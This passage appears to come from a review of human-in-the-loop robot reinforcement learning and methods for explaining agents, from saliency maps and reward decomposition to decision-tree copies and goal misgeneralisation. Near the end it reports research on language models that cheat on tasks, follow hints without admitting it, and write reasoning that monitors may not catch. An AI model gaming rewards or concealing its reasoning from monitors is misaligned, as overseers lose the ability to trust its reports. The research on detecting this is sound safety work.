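Then the robot practises while the operator watches. If the arm gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the operator takes over, corrects it and returns control. Operators step in often at first and less as the robot improves. They should avoid repeatedly completing the task themselves, because the Q-values then become too high and training can become unstable.

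HIL-SERL stores its experience in two buffers. One holds the demonstrations and the operator's corrections, and the other holds everything that happens during practice, including the corrections. Each update draws half its examples from each buffer. If the first buffer contains 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, any one step in the first is ten times as likely to be drawn as a step in the second. The human examples therefore still influence training when the robot's failed attempts make up most of the record.

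HIL-SERL uses human corrections to update the robot's Q-values, rather than training it to copy them as imitation learning would. The robot can therefore drop a clumsy correction once it finds something better. Discounting also pushes the robot to finish sooner.

The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and threading a timing belt over pulleys. On each of twelve individual tasks, the policy trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. For ten of the tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained an imitation policy with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of corrections. For the other two, they gave the imitation policy extra demonstrations. The imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds per task,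 compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the human contribution on three tasks:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the dashboard task, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not replace corrections. Corrections were not needed for flipping an object or for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where correcting the robot live would have been impractical. They seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and touches. The zeros in the table show what a real arm failed to learn in the practice it had. A robot with a good simulator and far more practice might do better.

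The perfect scores also seem to depend on the set-up. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested HIL-SERL on tasks in which objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. After 40 to 65 minutes of training, it closed a bin in 93% of trials, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 27%, and never hung a decorative knot on a hook. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, and the team had less reason to tune a rival system than its own. Even so, a fall from 100% to zero suggests that a larger workspace makes learning much harder.

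### Trainers who are inconsistent or late

Zhao and colleagues also examined the corrections themselves. In 20 demonstrations of the knot task, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely at the stages that needed precision. A robot that copies them closely at those stages is copying their fumbling. The team's own system, SiLRI, therefore lets the robot depart further from its trainers where they are less consistent:

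$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \;\le\; \kappa\,\sigma_{\beta}(s)$$

Here π(*s*) is the robot's action in state *s*, β(*s*) is the average human action there, σ (sigma) is the spread of the human actions, and κ (kappa) is a constant. If the spread is 1 mm at one point and 10 mm at another, the robot has ten times as much freedom at the second. SiLRI enforces the limit with an adjustable weight, like the λ in constrained reinforcement learning, but learns a separate weight for each state.

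SiLRI hung the knot in all 15 trials. On the same task, the success rate of an imitation system that learned from corrections fell to 40% during training as the operator added more poor corrections. Zhao and colleagues also had a skilled and an unskilled operator train robots to push the T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps to do the task, and the unskilled one needed 125. Across the two operators, SiLRI reached a success rate of about 74%, while the imitation system averaged 63%, with a confidence interval extending down to 40%. Two operators are too few to measure the general effect of skill, but it makes sense that a poor teacher does more harm to a robot that can only copy.

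Too much help can also make a robot dependent on it. Zhao and colleagues found this happened when operators stepped in at every small mistake, so they wrote a procedure for when to intervene. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, then lets it stray in later attempts until time runs out. If it strays badly at the same place twice, the operator steps in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The researchers admit that nobody could follow the procedure strictly.

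This advice is almost the reverse of what the Atari overseers had to do, which was to block every catastrophe. A teacher sometimes has to let the robot fail. One person can do both jobs only if something else makes most failures harmless. In these experiments, a limit on where the arm could move helped do that.

People also find it hard to judge when to step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when to intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

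Late reactions matter most when the system uses the takeover itself as a training signal. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the robot loses one point for the action immediately before a takeover. If the person reacts three seconds late, the penalty falls on the wrong action, and the same behaviour may be penalised one time and not the next.

The GAINS system estimates the range of rewards that may follow an action, not only the average, and chooses actions whose poorer outcomes are acceptable. Suppose one action leads to a total reward of 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The first has the better average, 4.5. But over the worst 70% of outcomes, the first averages about 2.1 and the second still averages 4, so a robot using that measure picks the second.

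In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94% success, well ahead of HIL-SERL and of RLIF, an earlier method that treats every intervention signal as reliable. People decided when to intervene in the simulations, but trained policies supplied the corrections, so the experiment did not test GAINS with clumsy human corrections. On the two simulated tasks where GAINS clearly beat the other methods, the corrections came from a policy trained with GAINS, which may have favoured it. The tests on two real tasks are better evidence because people also supplied the corrections. In those tests, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

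### Programs in place of the trainer

Since people are slow, inconsistent and expensive, several teams have tried to automate their part. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that most of a trainer's work goes into attempts that are going nowhere, and that catastrophic failures take up much less of it. Their program, also called UniIntervene, estimates how much progress the robot is making and takes over when progress stalls. It calculates a risk score:

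$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\bigr]$$

*V* is the estimated progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at success, and ε (epsilon) is the gain expected at each step. The sum adds up how far the last *K* steps fell short of that gain, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for ten steps. If all the steps count equally, the shortfall is 0.2. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 at *V* = 0.3 but only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 at *V* = 0.9, so a stall near the end counts for much less.

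When the risk passes a threshold, the program searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation. It finds a better position that the robot reached later in that attempt and steers the arm towards a similar one.

Deng and colleagues added this program to HIL-SERL and compared the two versions on five tasks. Success rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. With 20 test episodes per task, the difference in success is seven episodes in a hundred, which could be chance. The fall in human control is more convincing because it was large in every task. However, the 14.6% leaves out the episodes before training that filled the program's memory.

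AutoSERL, which appeared in July 2026, starts from a single successful demonstration. It uses that demonstration to guide the robot's exploration and brings the arm back when it enters a region the designers have marked as a failure. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it against their own newer system. When AutoSERL learned to insert a tube, people controlled only 0.1% of the steps, and the policy succeeded in 80% of trials. When it learned to fold a towel, people still controlled about a third of the steps. In another task, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not try the grasp again, so the robot went to the target without the ring.

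UniIntervene++ chooses between three controllers: the policy that is still learning, one that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and one that follows a plan for the particular task, such as opening the gripper, lining it up and grasping again. The system learns a Q-value for each and subtracts a small penalty whenever it uses either of the last two. It also makes the learning policy work unaided from time to time, because otherwise it might keep choosing a reliable helper and never collect evidence that the policy had improved.

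Lin and colleagues report these averages over five tasks:

| System | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Despite the last figure, the robot had substantial help during training, with UniIntervene++ assisting on 56% of steps, nearly all of them through its automatic controllers. When Lin and colleagues removed the task plan, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. The plan, which has to suit the task, supplied knowledge that a trainer would otherwise have provided through the hand controller. The learning policy did take over more control as it improved. In the ring task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

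The share of steps under human control is also an unstable measure. Both papers come from the same group at Nanyang Technological University and use the same model of robot arm, yet HIL-SERL's share for wiping a whiteboard is 30.5% in the first and 63.1% in the second. Part of the difference may be due to how readily the operator stepped in. UniIntervene's shares for that task and for inserting a tube are the same in both papers, which suggests that Lin and colleagues reused the earlier figures.

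All of these systems still have a person available to step in. Deng and colleagues rely on one for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. UniIntervene++ lets a person override all three controllers, which is needed mainly early in training, when the untrained policy may move into unsafe positions. Lin and colleagues also kept a human override in their test of AutoSERL. An override works only if someone is watching, so a person who controls less than 1% of the steps may still have to stay for the whole session, which lasted between 29 and 131 minutes. The systems therefore greatly reduce manual correction but may save much less of the operator's time.

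### Explanations between trainer and agent

Retzlaff and colleagues want the agent to explain itself to its trainer at this stage. The trainers in these experiments guided the agent by watching the game or the robot. They could see that an arm had missed the slot or that the Coyote was about to catch the bird, and they didn't need to know how the policy had chosen its action. People can therefore guide an agent that doesn't explain itself, at least on tasks where the mistakes are visible.

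Explanations might still be useful. Luo and colleagues mapped the robot's Q-values to analyse why training had worked, and found that practice gradually created a funnel of positions from which the arm could reliably reach the memory slot. An operator who saw such a map during training might notice where the robot still needed help, but that would need testing.

More information might also help people decide when to step in, which they do inconsistently. UniIntervene's progress estimate could appear on a screen as a warning that the robot had stalled. The operator would then know when to look, but not why the policy had failed, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a program can often act on the warning directly.

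Explanations can also go from the trainer to the agent. When an overseer blocks an action, the Blocker receives a picture and a label, but neither shows which part of the picture mattered. Saunders and colleagues propose that trainers also indicate what caused the catastrophe, so that the Blocker can learn from fewer examples, but they did not test this. In Road Runner, where their Blocker failed, touching the Coyote was dangerous anywhere on the screen. A trainer who could point to the Coyote might have prevented the Blocker from relying on the bird's position.

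Two groups have tried having trainers explain their feedback to the agent. Guan and colleagues had the trainer mark the parts of an image that mattered, as well as rating the action as good or bad. The learning program then altered the unmarked parts so that the agent would learn to ignore them. Karalus and Lindner used counterfactuals, in which the trainer describes what would have had to be different for an action to be right. Both groups report faster learning than from ratings alone. These results support explanations as a way of teaching, but they don't show whether the trainer needs explanations from the agent, or how much effort the trainer saves. Marking parts of an image takes longer than pressing a key, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of the trainer's time.

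## How explanations of an agent are produced

A trainer can mark the Coyote on the screen to show the agent which part of the image matters. Marking the image is less useful for explaining the agent's actions to people, because an agent chooses actions for their later effects. When an image classifier labels a photograph "oak", its task ends with the label, so the pixels that most affected the label partly explain it. The forestry robot may turn left because of a tree it will reach in ten minutes, or because turning right would leave it short of battery in the afternoon, and neither reason appears in the camera image. An explanation of the turn has to cover the expected outcomes of going left and going right under the policy, as well as the image.

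*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action.

### Marking what affected the action

For a policy that works from images, the usual explanation of a single action is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. Greydanus and colleagues described a popular way to make one in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), because they found that the earlier maps, based on gradients, were generally poor. A program blurs one small patch of the image, runs the policy again and measures how far the output moves:

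$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(x) - \pi(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the original image, *xᵢ* is the same image with patch *i* blurred, and π gives the network's score for each action. Suppose the robot's network scores walking at 2 and stopping at 1. If blurring a puddle changes the scores to 1 and 2, the puddle's saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring the sky doesn't change the scores, the sky's saliency is 0, so the puddle appears bright on the map and the sky appears dark.

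The map would highlight the puddle just as brightly if the blur had changed the scores to 3 and 0. It therefore doesn't show whether the puddle made the robot favour walking, as in the first case, or stopping, as in the second. It also doesn't show what the robot expected to happen at the puddle.

For policies that work from a list of measurements, Shapley values do a similar job and do keep the direction of the effect. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The value for input *i* is

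$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs and *v*(*C*) is the policy's output when only the inputs in *C* are known. The formula averages what input *i* adds over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose the robot takes the track with probability 0.5 when it knows nothing, 0.6 when it knows the slope, 0.8 when it knows the moisture of the soil and 1 when it knows both. Slope adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. Moisture gets 0.35, and the two add up to the full rise of 0.5.

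A trained policy has no output when an input is missing, so the program has to fill in a value. Arbitrary values can create situations that the policy never meets, and its behaviour in them means little. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes averaging over values that occur alongside the known ones when the policy runs. Blurring part of an image raises the same difficulty, because real scenes don't contain neat round patches of blur.

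### Testing the maps

Researchers can often test an explanation's fidelity without human subjects. The deletion test that Retzlaff and colleagues suggest is a poor check on a saliency map made by blurring parts of the input, because the map already records the effects of such deletions and would nearly always pass. When a person later looks at the map and concludes that the agent has learned to do something, that conclusion is doubtful.

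In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps of agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then turned three such explanations into predictions. They used rebuilt versions of two Atari games in which a researcher can move objects and still produce a possible scene from the game. The trained network stays fixed. If it has learned to recognise an object, the object should remain salient wherever it appears.

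In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, skilled agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Saliency maps seemed to support this because they highlighted the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of aiming at tunnels.

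In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which is rather strange, but they gave almost no information about how it used the score.

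The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Enemies close to the player had looked brighter to the researchers, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Moving the enemies nearer also had almost no effect on their saliency.

The results come from two games and one learning algorithm, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead people. They do support Atrey and colleagues' proposal to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by experiment.

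### Splitting the expected reward

A saliency map leaves out the consequences of an action, while a Q-value includes them but squeezes them into one number. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed it as a way to compare actions by their trade-offs. The designer splits the reward into types that mean something to a person, and the agent learns a Q-value for each type *c*:

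$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the forestry robot can reach a rare tree by cutting across soft ground or by following a track. Its reward has parts for speed, safety and energy. Tipping over costs 80 points, and the robot's estimates correspond to a risk of 5% on the soft ground and 0.5% on the track. With discounting left aside, the Q-values might be:

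| Path | Speed | Safety | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft ground | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Track | 6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 4 |
| Difference | +4 | −3.6 | +0.6 | +1 |

The robot crosses the soft ground. A forester who sees only the totals, 5 for the soft ground and 4 for the track, might conclude that the robot has failed to notice the danger. The safety column shows that the estimate already includes the danger, at a realistic 5%, and that the gain in speed outweighs it. More training would not change the choice, but a higher penalty for tipping over would. If the penalty were more than about 102 points, the robot would take the track, because the extra 4.5% risk on the soft ground would then outweigh the 4.6 points gained there in speed and energy.

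If the safety figure for the soft ground had been −0.4, the robot would have been treating soft ground as no riskier than the track, and the developer would instead have needed to look at its training or its sensors. A person can learn this from six numbers without examining the network.

Such a table becomes hard to read when the reward has many parts, as with the nine-part reward for the Gigaflow driving policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore introduced the minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In this example, the 4 points gained on speed exceed the 3.6 lost on safety, so the explanation would leave out energy.

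The parts add up to the true total only if they all describe the same future behaviour. The speed estimate must not assume that the robot will hurry from now on while the safety estimate assumes that it will creep. A suitable learning rule updates every part with the same next action *a*\*, the one with the highest total:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a) \right]$$

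This is the ordinary Q-learning update applied to one type of reward at a time. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that, in a simulated highway, an agent with a split reward learned about as well as one with a single reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward splitting to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, and uses it to find out why an agent is failing to learn.

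Even with the reward decomposed, the table doesn't show why the robot puts the risk at 5%. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) partly addresses this by making a separate saliency map for each type of reward, so a forester could see which part of the image affected the safety estimate. The table also doesn't show when the reward will arrive, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out. A safety cost of 4 might lie entirely in the next ten seconds or be spread over the afternoon, and someone should stop the robot only in the first case.

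*TalkToAgent* (2025) splits Q-values both by type of reward and by time. A language model saves the designer some work by rewriting the reward function's code to return the parts separately. A developer can check the new code by confirming that the parts still add up to the original reward. Decomposing a reward requires it to have meaningful parts, though. HIL-SERL rewarded its robots only for finishing the task, so their reward has only one part.

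### Choosing moments to show

A table for one fork in the path says little about how the robot behaves over a week, and nobody wants to watch a week of recordings. A policy summary is a short collection of clips, and the difficulty lies in choosing them. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced, picks the states where the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the measure of importance as

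$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the everyday example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where the wrong choice means a long detour. For the forestry robot, suppose the options at the fork are worth 5, 4 and 0 (for turning back). The fork's importance is then 5, the difference between the highest and lowest values. On a straight piece of track, going on, pausing and reversing might be worth 4, 3.9 and 3.8, which gives an importance of 0.2. As the robot runs, the program keeps a fixed number of clips. When the robot reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the program replaces the old state with the new one. It also saves the moments around each state so that the viewer sees the action in context.

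The result can be five clips of nearly the same fork. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already saved and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important situations that look different.

Very bad options can also distort which moments are selected. While the robot drives beside a steep bank, keeping straight might be worth 6, slowing down 5.9 and steering over the edge −80. The importance, measured as the gap between the best and worst actions, is then 86 at every moment, even though any sensible policy would avoid the edge. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* uses a variant that compares the best action with the second best, which gives 0.1 here and 1 at the fork.

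A more serious weakness is that the Q-values come from the agent. If the robot has never learned that a certain kind of moss hides deep mud, its estimates for crossing the moss and going round it will be close, and the program will leave that moment out. The largest gaps in Q-values pick out examples of the agent's best performance, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes, so an evaluator who relied on them alone would see a flattering sample. The paper therefore adds other criteria for selecting moments.

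### Asking what would have been different

People often ask "why this and not that?", and several methods use comparison to answer that question. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the state that would have changed the action. For the robot at the fork, a program can raise the estimated risk on the soft ground until the choice changes, which happens at 6.25%, since 10 − 1 − (0.0625 × 80) = 4. The forester then knows that the present choice is close. Finding such a change is harder with a camera image, because the program has to search among millions of pixel values and may produce an image that could never occur in a real forest. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining agents.

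Explanations can also compare where each action would lead. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) trains the agent to estimate, alongside its Q-values, how often it will visit each later state after a given action. These estimates form a map for each action, and subtracting one map from another shows how the expected futures differ. In a small taxi game, this showed that the best and second-best actions belonged to two different routes that were equally good. The Q-values alone would have shown only a tie. Developers have to build the method in before training, and the maps are only approximate when a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

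Madumal and colleagues take a causal approach in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). Their example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. The method works as follows:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and through which actions.
2. While the agent trains, the program fits an equation to each link in the graph.
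3. When someone asks why the agent did A instead of B, the program follows the chain of effects from each action to the goal.
4. It reports where the two chains differ.

For the forestry robot, the graph might run from the choice of path to wheel slip, then to battery use, then to the number of trees surveyed that day. The answer to "why not the soft ground?" could be that the wheels would slip, the battery would run down sooner and the robot would survey 11 trees instead of 14. A forester would probably find that more natural than a table of Q-values. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper by the same group, adds explanations in which one action is taken to make another possible later.

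*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticises the method because someone has to supply the graph in advance and because the fitted equations predict the agent's behaviour poorly. The explanations may also fail to match the agent's actual reasons, since the graph describes how the forest works, while the policy is a separate network that may have learned something else. If the robot keeps to the track only because the track resembles its training images, an explanation based on wheel slip is true of the forest but is not the reason for the robot's choice.

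### Copying the network into a tree

All the methods so far leave the policy as it is and add a commentary. Another approach is to train a simpler policy to imitate the network, and then read the copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and end in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

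1. The network plays, and the program records each state and the action taken.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes take it to states that the network would not have reached, so the program asks what the network would do there and adds the answers to the records.
4. After many rounds of fitting and playing, the program keeps the best tree.

When it fits the tree, VIPER draws each state with a probability in proportion to

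$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the value of the network's own choice. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight is the same quantity as the importance in HIGHLIGHTS. The fork counts 25 times as much as the straight piece of track, so the tree spends its questions where a mistake would be expensive. For Pong, this cut the size of a perfect tree from 7,967 nodes (questions and final actions) to 769.

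Bastani and colleagues report how the trees performed on tasks of different difficulty:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree for the runner loses only 4% of the score, but it has nearly 10,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read. A person can still trace the path behind any one decision, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats deep VIPER trees as uninterpretable because people cannot do the computation themselves.

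Computers can make better use of such a tree than people can. On a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues had a proof program examine a tree of 31 nodes that had played perfectly in every test. In under five seconds, the program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and ran the program again, which proved that the new tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other flaws.

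Newer results show that copying can lose much more of a network's score. Qian and colleagues copied networks trained with several algorithms into decision trees. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the trees kept 82%, 55% and 46% of the network's score, depending on the training algorithm. In the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, they kept roughly all of it, not counting networks that had learned only to repeat one action.

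Fidelity here is the share of states in which a copy chooses the same action as the network it imitates. For one Lunar Lander network, a decision tree agreed in 78% of states and earned 46% of the network's score. A simpler formula, logistic regression, agreed in only 73% but earned nearly twice the network's score. A less faithful copy can evidently score higher, so neither measure can replace the other.

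Fidelity averaged over states is a weak guarantee of how well a copy of a policy performs, unless the average gives more weight to the states that matter. Bastani and colleagues show this with an extreme case, a corridor with a prize behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the door, which it passes, and wins nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the best policy.

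For a decision tree to be readable, its structure must be clear and it must also test features that a person can understand. In Ms. Pac-Man, the first test in one of Qian and colleagues' trees is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the image, and it has no name. The Lunar Lander trees test speed, angle and contact with the ground, which a person can follow. VIPER's Pong tree likewise received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so it did not need to extract them from the image.

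### Explaining a network or replacing it

Once a tree performs well enough, a developer might as well use it in place of the network. The tree is then the policy, so its fidelity to the network no longer matters. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for replacing black boxes with interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user who cannot tell which tenth has little reason to trust it in any of them. By that standard, the tree that disagreed with its network in 22% of states is a poor explanation of the network.

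Rudin also thinks that when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful measurements, a careful developer can usually find a readable model that performs about as well as a black box. She therefore disputes the usual reason given for using black boxes, that they perform better.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) takes the opposing view, describing a trade-off in which more powerful models are harder to understand. One of its examples fits this trade-off only partly. Verma and colleagues replaced a network that drove a simulated racing car with a short, readable program. The network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noisy and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not seen in training. Which performs better depends on whether the developer cares more about speed or about handling sensor faults.

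The evidence from agents mostly supports Rudin where her claim is strongest, which is for measurements rather than images. A tree with three nodes can balance a pole using measurements, and the racing program also received measurements. The argument that networks perform better is much stronger for camera images and language. No one has a readable tree that recognizes soft ground in images as well as a network does, let alone one that writes a helpful reply. A forestry robot could use a network to classify the ground and a tree to choose the path. The forester could then see that the robot avoided a patch because the network classified it as soft, but not why the network classified it that way.

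Rudin's objection is also weaker when the explanation is used only to find possible faults. If a developer checks each suspected fault in the real policy, an error in the imperfect copy only wastes some time. An error may do more harm when an operator has to act on the explanation immediately.

### Reasoning that the agent writes down

Agents built from language models often write out their reasoning before they act, an explanation that a game-playing network cannot offer. It does not require computing a map or fitting a tree, and it can discuss later consequences and rejected alternatives in ordinary words. The written reasoning is also part of the process that produces the action, since the model generates each new word from the words already written. But much of the computation inside the network never appears as text, and the written reasoning may differ from how the model actually reached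 its answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by changing something and looking for the effect, much as Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps. They may add a hint to the answer to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. They may also cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the final answer changes. If it does not, the written steps probably did not produce it.

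Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether models' written reasoning is reliable is mixed. Reasoning models often follow a hint without mentioning it, as the larger Olmo model sometimes did with a loophole. But written reasoning also contains a good deal of true information, and monitors that read it have caught cheating that was hard to detect from the actions alone. The reasoning seems most reliable on tasks too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, because the model then has to do part of the computation in the text.

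If a model writes that it will look up the hidden tests and then does so, the text is good evidence of how it got the result. The absence of suspicious text is much weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened, especially if training penalised the model for writing about cheating.

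## Evaluation: whether explanations help people judge an agent before release

Before release, someone has to decide whether a trained agent is good enough, usually based on its test scores. Retzlaff and colleagues want those people to have explanations too, because a policy can score highly while relying on the wrong thing. Experiments confirm that this can happen, but they provide only patchy evidence that explanations solve the problem.

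### An agent that learned a different goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably by practising on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

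In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to new surroundings, but it appears to pursue a goal other than the one specified by its reward. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a badly chosen reward, as the boat in CoastRunners did. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the agent scored poorly on it once the coin moved. A more careful reward for reaching the coin would not have helped, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same points in every training level.

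"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues define it in a way that a program can test. Take the path τ (tau) that the agent follows in the new surroundings. One probability, *p*_goal, measures how likely that path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The other, *p*_rule, measures how likely it would be if the agent followed a fixed rule that reacts to its surroundings without aiming at anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

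$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$$

The researchers tried this on invented paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the target's old location, the first probability was, by their figures, about 8 million times the second. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the second was larger, so that agent counts as incompetent rather than misdirected. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, so in CoinRun they had to infer the goal from further experiments.

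The forestry robot could fail in the same way. Suppose every rare tree in its training forest stood at the end of a track. A robot that had learned to drive to the end of any track would pass every test in that forest, but in another forest it would drive past a rare tree halfway along a track.

### What a run of successes proves

Ordinary failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record still allows at 95% confidence:

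$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at 1,000 operations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 100 days |

These are upper limits, and an agent that passes 300 trials may never fail. The robot arms trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, but those trials don't rule out a 3% failure rate. A team with one physical robot usually can't run the 300,000 trials that a simulator can easily supply.

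The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. The CoinRun agent could have passed a million levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and that record would have given no evidence of how it would behave with the coin in the middle.

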